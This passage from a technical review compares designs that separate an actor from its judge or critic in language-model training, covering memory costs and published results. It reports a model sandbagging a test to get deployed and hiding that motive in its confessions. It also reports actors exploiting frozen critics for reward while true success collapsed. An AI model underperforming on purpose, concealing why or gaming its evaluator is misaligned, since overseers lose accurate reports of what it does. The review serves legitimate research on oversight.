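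Training made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour in its confessions on most of the researchers' other tests, but not on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model had a reason to score below 50% on that test, because a higher score would keep it from being deployed. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so in order to be deployed. Confessions can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, though a monitor reading the model's reasoning might notice them.

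A model confesses using the same weights that produced its answer, in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own patches too generously in this setting. Barak and colleagues think the setup may have an advantage, because the model can use internal information about what it did that another judge would lack. They have not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about another model's.

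## What it costs to separate the two roles

Giving the judge its own weights prevents two of the problems with a shared model: training the actor can damage the judge, and the actor can raise its reward by making the judge more lenient. But the developer then needs more memory and computation, and has to keep two sets of weights in step. How much this adds depends mostly on how much of the model the developer duplicates.

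### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB of memory at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. Training all of it takes far more. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. A common setup uses 2 bytes for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 4 for each average, which adds up to 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB in total.

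An adapter 1% the size of a 7-billion-parameter model has 70 million parameters. It adds 0.14 GB of memory to the frozen base when the model runs and about 1.1 GB during training.

| Arrangement | Running both roles | Training |
|---|---|---|
| One fully trained model for both roles | 14 GB | 112 GB |
| Two fully trained models | 28 GB | 224 GB |
| Fully trained actor, frozen copy as judge | 28 GB | 126 GB |
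| Frozen base, one adapter for both roles | 14.1 GB | 15.1 GB |
| Frozen base, one adapter for each role | 14.3 GB | 16.2 GB |

These figures leave out the working memory for each trajectory, which can be large when the trajectory is long. Separating the roles doubles the memory with full training and adds about 1 GB with adapters.

Two adapters also let each role have its own data and learning rate, and SELU's actor and critic learned best at rates that differed tenfold. In *The Time Value of Evolution* (2026), the actor and the critic are adapters on one frozen model with 8.19 billion parameters. Each adapter is about 5% of the model's size and has its own training objective. In each round, the actor makes eight passes over the data and the critic makes ten. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a setup that needs even less memory and fits on one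 24 GB graphics card. This setup compresses a 4-billion-parameter base model to 4 bits per weight and runs the generator's adapter and the critic's adapter one after the other.

Separate weights also require some extra computation. A model that judges in the conversation where it acted can reuse its stored calculations, while an adapter or a second model has to read the trajectory again. But a shared model must also reread it when judging in a fresh context, which is the way to avoid self-attribution bias. An adapter therefore adds little computation if the developer already uses a fresh context.

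### The older debate over policy and value networks

Reinforcement learning researchers also had to choose whether the policy network, which acts, and the value network, which serves as the critic, should share weights. Their evidence only partly applies here, because a value estimate, unlike a verdict, depends on which actor will finish the attempt. If an agent is standing at the side table with a cold mug, the value might be 0.2 for an actor that usually puts the mug down and 0.9 for one that usually goes back to heat it. Once the attempt has ended with the cold mug on the table, the right verdict is "failure" for either actor. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that a reward model can stay fixed during training, but a value network has to change with the actor.

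Sharing a network lets the two roles benefit from each other's useful features, but it can also make them interfere with each other. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) adds a practical drawback: a shared network all but forces both roles to train on the same data the same number of times.

Their method alternates between two phases. In the first, separate policy and value networks train without affecting each other. In the second, the policy network also learns to predict value, with a penalty for any change in its choice of actions:

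loss = error in predicted value + change in the policy

This gives the policy network useful features while disturbing its behaviour as little as possible. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, the method needed less experience to learn than ordinary PPO in nearly every game. The two roles also benefited from different amounts of training. One pass over each batch of experience was about enough for the policy, while extra value training kept helping up to about six passes. Ordinary PPO worked best with three, apparently as a compromise.

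On Procgen, PPO did worse with two unconnected networks than with a shared one, because the policy lost the features that value training provides. Cobbe and colleagues' main method needs about twice as many parameters as PPO, but a single-network version did almost as well. That version stops the value error from changing the shared weights during the first phase and allows it to in the second. Much of the benefit therefore came from controlling when each role could change the shared weights.

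The result was different for language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained GPT-3-style models to write summaries that people prefer. They gave the value network completely separate parameters so that its updates would not partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Separate networks clearly did better than a shared one but needed more memory. Including the fixed reward model and fixed copy of the original policy that their setup also used, the arithmetic above gives about 252 GB for 7-billion-parameter models with a separate value network and 140 GB with a shared one.

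Different starting points may explain the disagreement. The Procgen networks began with random weights, so a second source of features could help them a lot. A pretrained language model already has good features, so a badly fitting second objective can do more harm. That suggests more caution about sharing weights in language models, though summarisation and video games differ in many other ways.

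Later work gives more reasons to keep the training settings separate. *DNA* (2022) recommends independent networks because the policy's training signal is much noisier than the value network's. *S3AC* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, sets the critic's learning rate at five times the actor's. In *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a command-line terminal, the ratio is 15. On some runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the ratio from 10 to 20 improved the critic's explained variance from −39 to +0.11, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. In SELU, by contrast, the critic needed the lower rate. There is no general rule for which role should learn faster, which is another reason to set the two rates separately.

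A value network can be smaller than the actor. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes AsyPPO, a method that replaces one large critic with several small ones, each trained on a separate part of the data, and cuts system overhead by more than 20%. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) uses a lightweight critic that takes the actor's internal features as input. This avoids a second large model and its optimiser memory, but the paper makes no claim about running time.

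### What a separate judge adds

The benefit of separating the roles is harder to measure than the extra memory it requires. A fair test would compare a separately trained actor and judge with one model trained for both roles on the same data. None of four recent designs that separate the roles was tested this way, although for three of them the separate judge was compared with the actor's own model, prompted to judge.

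*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge adapter to a model that solves mathematics and coding problems. *RL Tango* (2025) trains two full models side by side, one to solve mathematics problems and one to check the solutions. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a second model that writes feedback on its proposed actions, a method called Critique-Guided Improvement. *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a small open model supervise Claude Sonnet 4. Each row below uses a different benchmark, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

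| Design | Weights added for the judge | No judge | Actor's model as judge, by prompt | Separately trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Adapter, about 1% | 68.7% | 67.9% | 78.8% |
| *RL Tango* | Second 7B model | 37.0% | Not tested | 46.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Second 8B model | 12.7 | 10.2 | 61.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Separate 8B model | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.5% |

The last two columns differ in training as well as in weights, so separation alone explains only part of the gap between them. Only Jiang and colleagues' results let us roughly separate the two effects. Replacing Claude as the judge with Qwen3-8B, with no training as a judge, raised success by 2.2 percentage points, from 61.0% to 63.2%. Training Qwen to judge added another 2.3 points, bringing success to 65.5%.

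### An adapter that reads the generator's mistakes

Oh and colleagues worked with diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks instead of writing strictly from left to right. Their judge scores the partial solution after each block of 32 tokens. If the score is below 0.5, the generator writes four alternatives for that block, and the system keeps the original unless an alternative scores higher. It can do this up to three times per problem.

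The judge learned from the generator's own work. The researchers collected four solutions to each of 2,000 school mathematics problems and labelled every partial solution by whether the final answer was right. They then compared four ways of scoring the blocks, with the same rewriting procedure each time:

| Source of the score | Problems solved | Computation, compared with no judge |
|---|---|---|
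| Generator's confidence in its tokens | 72.2% | 2.5 times |
| Generator asked whether the work is correct | 67.9% | 3.6 times |
| Small trained network reading the generator's unchanged internal state | 74.2% | 3.1 times |
| The same, with a trained adapter | 78.8% | 2.1 times |

Asking the generator to judge its own work was the most expensive option and did slightly worse than having no judge. On a sample of complete and partial solutions, its answers had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for the adapter. The third row shows that the generator's internal state contained useful information about its mistakes, but a prompt failed to bring it out. That is a good reason to build the judge on the generator's weights instead of starting with a separate model.

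The adapter version also uses the least compute, probably because a more accurate judge triggers fewer unnecessary rewrites. It corrected 154 wrong answers and made 20 right ones wrong. Switching the adapter off leaves the original generator unchanged, so the judge's training can't interfere with it. The researchers didn't train the generator's own weights for both roles, so it is unknown whether a jointly trained model would have matched the adapter. The tasks also required single answers, not agent trajectories.

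### Two models that train together

*RL Tango* trains both models with reinforcement learning. The generator earns a reward for a correct final answer and a smaller one for each step the judge approves. The judge earns its reward when its overall verdict matches the known answer, so neither model can earn more by making the judge lenient. The generator gets three updates for every one the judge gets.

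The average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 9 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Some of the benchmarks are very small, so the rise from 10% to 20% on AIME 2025 means six problems solved instead of three. The rise from 74.6% to 81.4% on the 500 problems of MATH500 is stronger evidence. The generator matched GRPO's 200-step performance after only 60 training steps, but this comparison excludes the compute used to run and train the judge.

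Separate weights didn't protect the judge from bad training data. Early on, most of the generator's solutions were wrong, so the judge quickly learned to reject everything. The researchers fixed this by making whichever kind of solution was rarer, correct or wrong, count more in training.

### A critic that advises an agent

Yang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B for both the actor and the critic, with separate weights. At each step the actor proposes five actions. The critic grades each action on whether it helps, whether the environment allows it and whether it wastes effort, and suggests a revision. The actor then chooses its final action, so each step takes 11 model outputs instead of one.

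Adding the critic raised the average score in the table from 12.7 to 61.4 across a simulated shop, school science experiments and a crafting game. But the critic had information about the tasks that the actor lacked, because it was trained on critiques that GPT-4 wrote with an expert's solution in view. An actor already trained on expert runs scored 51.7 alone and 62.2 with the critic. According to the paper, the critic's science tasks were also sampled from the science benchmark's test set, which could inflate the score if they overlap with the evaluation tasks.

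Self-criticism lowered the actor's average by about 2 points before training and by about 18 points, to 34.1, after it. Learning to act may have made the model a worse critic, as happened in SELU. However, the trained actor also lost 20 points on the shopping tasks when GPT-4o wrote the critiques, so the actor's poor use of advice probably caused some of the loss. Yang and colleagues reduced that problem by training the actor on examples of critiques and the revised actions that followed. After three rounds, the actor and critic together averaged 74.2, compared with 58.2 for an actor trained repeatedly on its own successful runs without a critic.

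### Small critics for large actors

Many developers can't train their actor because they use a company's model through an API, but they can still train a critic. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes a small critic that learns from a larger model's feedback and then gives a fixed coding agent general guidance at regular intervals.

Jiang and colleagues' critic checks a customer-service agent, Claude, only when the agent is about to change something, such as a booking. The critic looks for actions that break company policy and valid requests that Claude is wrongly refusing. If it objects, Claude revises the action before carrying it out. To train the critic, the researchers found tasks that Claude often failed alone, had the untrained critic supervise new attempts, and kept the successful ones in which it had intervened.

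Without training, the larger Qwen critics did better. Success was 62.5% with Qwen3-4B, 63.2% with the 8-billion-parameter version and 65.3% with the 32-billion-parameter version. With the trained 8-billion-parameter critic, it was 65.5%. At 16 bits, the trained critic takes up about 16 GB and the 32-billion-parameter one 64 GB, so training gave about the same result with a quarter of the memory.

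Surprisingly, Claude was a less useful critic of itself than a model with 4 billion parameters, though the differences are small. Replacing Claude with the untrained Qwen3-8B as the critic added fewer than two successes per run on the 50 airline tasks and about one on the 115 retail tasks. The critics ranked in the same order on a travel-planning benchmark, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The result fits the evidence that checking across model families catches more mistakes, but the researchers didn't measure how many of Claude's errors each critic approved. They list extra cost and delay as drawbacks of the method.

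### Keeping the judge up to date

A judge with its own weights doesn't become more lenient as the actor trains, but it can become less accurate as the actor's work changes. Oh and colleagues' results show how much a judge can depend on whose work it learned from. Their coding judge ranked a working program above a failing one for the same problem 94% of the time on one benchmark and 84% on another. It was still useful but considerably less reliable on programs from the same generator before fine-tuning, at 76% and 62%.

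The risk is greater when the actor trains against the judge's score. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a frozen critic supplied the training signal for a model learning to combine four numbers to make 24. The critic's average score rose from about 3 to over 80 on an open-ended scale, while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Giving the critic more training beforehand didn't prevent this, but updating it after every step of the actor's training did. The method follows the critic's gradients directly, which probably lets the actor find the critic's weaknesses faster than training on scores alone would. In *Soft-SVeRL*, which used only scores, a frozen judge prevented collapse but the actor didn't improve.

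A frozen critic can be a reasonable choice. Yang and colleagues kept theirs fixed for three rounds while the actor improved, but the environment still decided which runs succeeded. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) goes further and proposes using a frozen value network as the only reward. Late in its training, that kind of critic ranked attempts from ten versions of an actor with an AUROC of about 0.96. Within a single problem, where it couldn't gain from knowing which problems are easy, its AUROC was about 0.84. Ranking existing attempts is easier than staying accurate once an actor starts to exploit the critic's mistakes.

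Updating the judge for each new version of the actor requires fresh attempts with reliable labels, and labeling an agent's attempts may require a working test environment or a person. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes another difficulty for critics that give advice. Their suggestions must be ones the current actor can carry out but demanding enough to improve its work, so the method updates the two models in turn.

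Freezing the judge can also fail because it was poor to begin with. In a small test with 1.5-billion-parameter models, *RL Tango*'s generator ended up less accurate with a frozen judge than with no judge. Its accuracy didn't rise for the first 20 training steps, because the judge's feedback on individual reasoning steps was misleading.

### Errors that separate weights leave in place

Duplicating a model doesn't by itself make its verdicts more accurate. Two identical copies with the same prompt give the same range of answers as one, but take up an extra 14 GB. The copies become different only through training, and what they learn depends on the labels. Oh and colleagues' adapter could recognise the generator's mistakes because it was trained on thousands of them labelled as wrong. Training it on the generator's own judgments would not have provided that correction.

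Even with good labels, two models from one base start with the same gaps in their knowledge, and training on one set of tasks may not fill the gaps that matter on another. Adapters are the cheapest way to separate the roles, but they can't avoid this problem because each adapter only works with the base it was made for. A developer who is already paying to run a second full model can choose a judge from another family, which takes up no more memory than a second copy of the actor if it is the same size.
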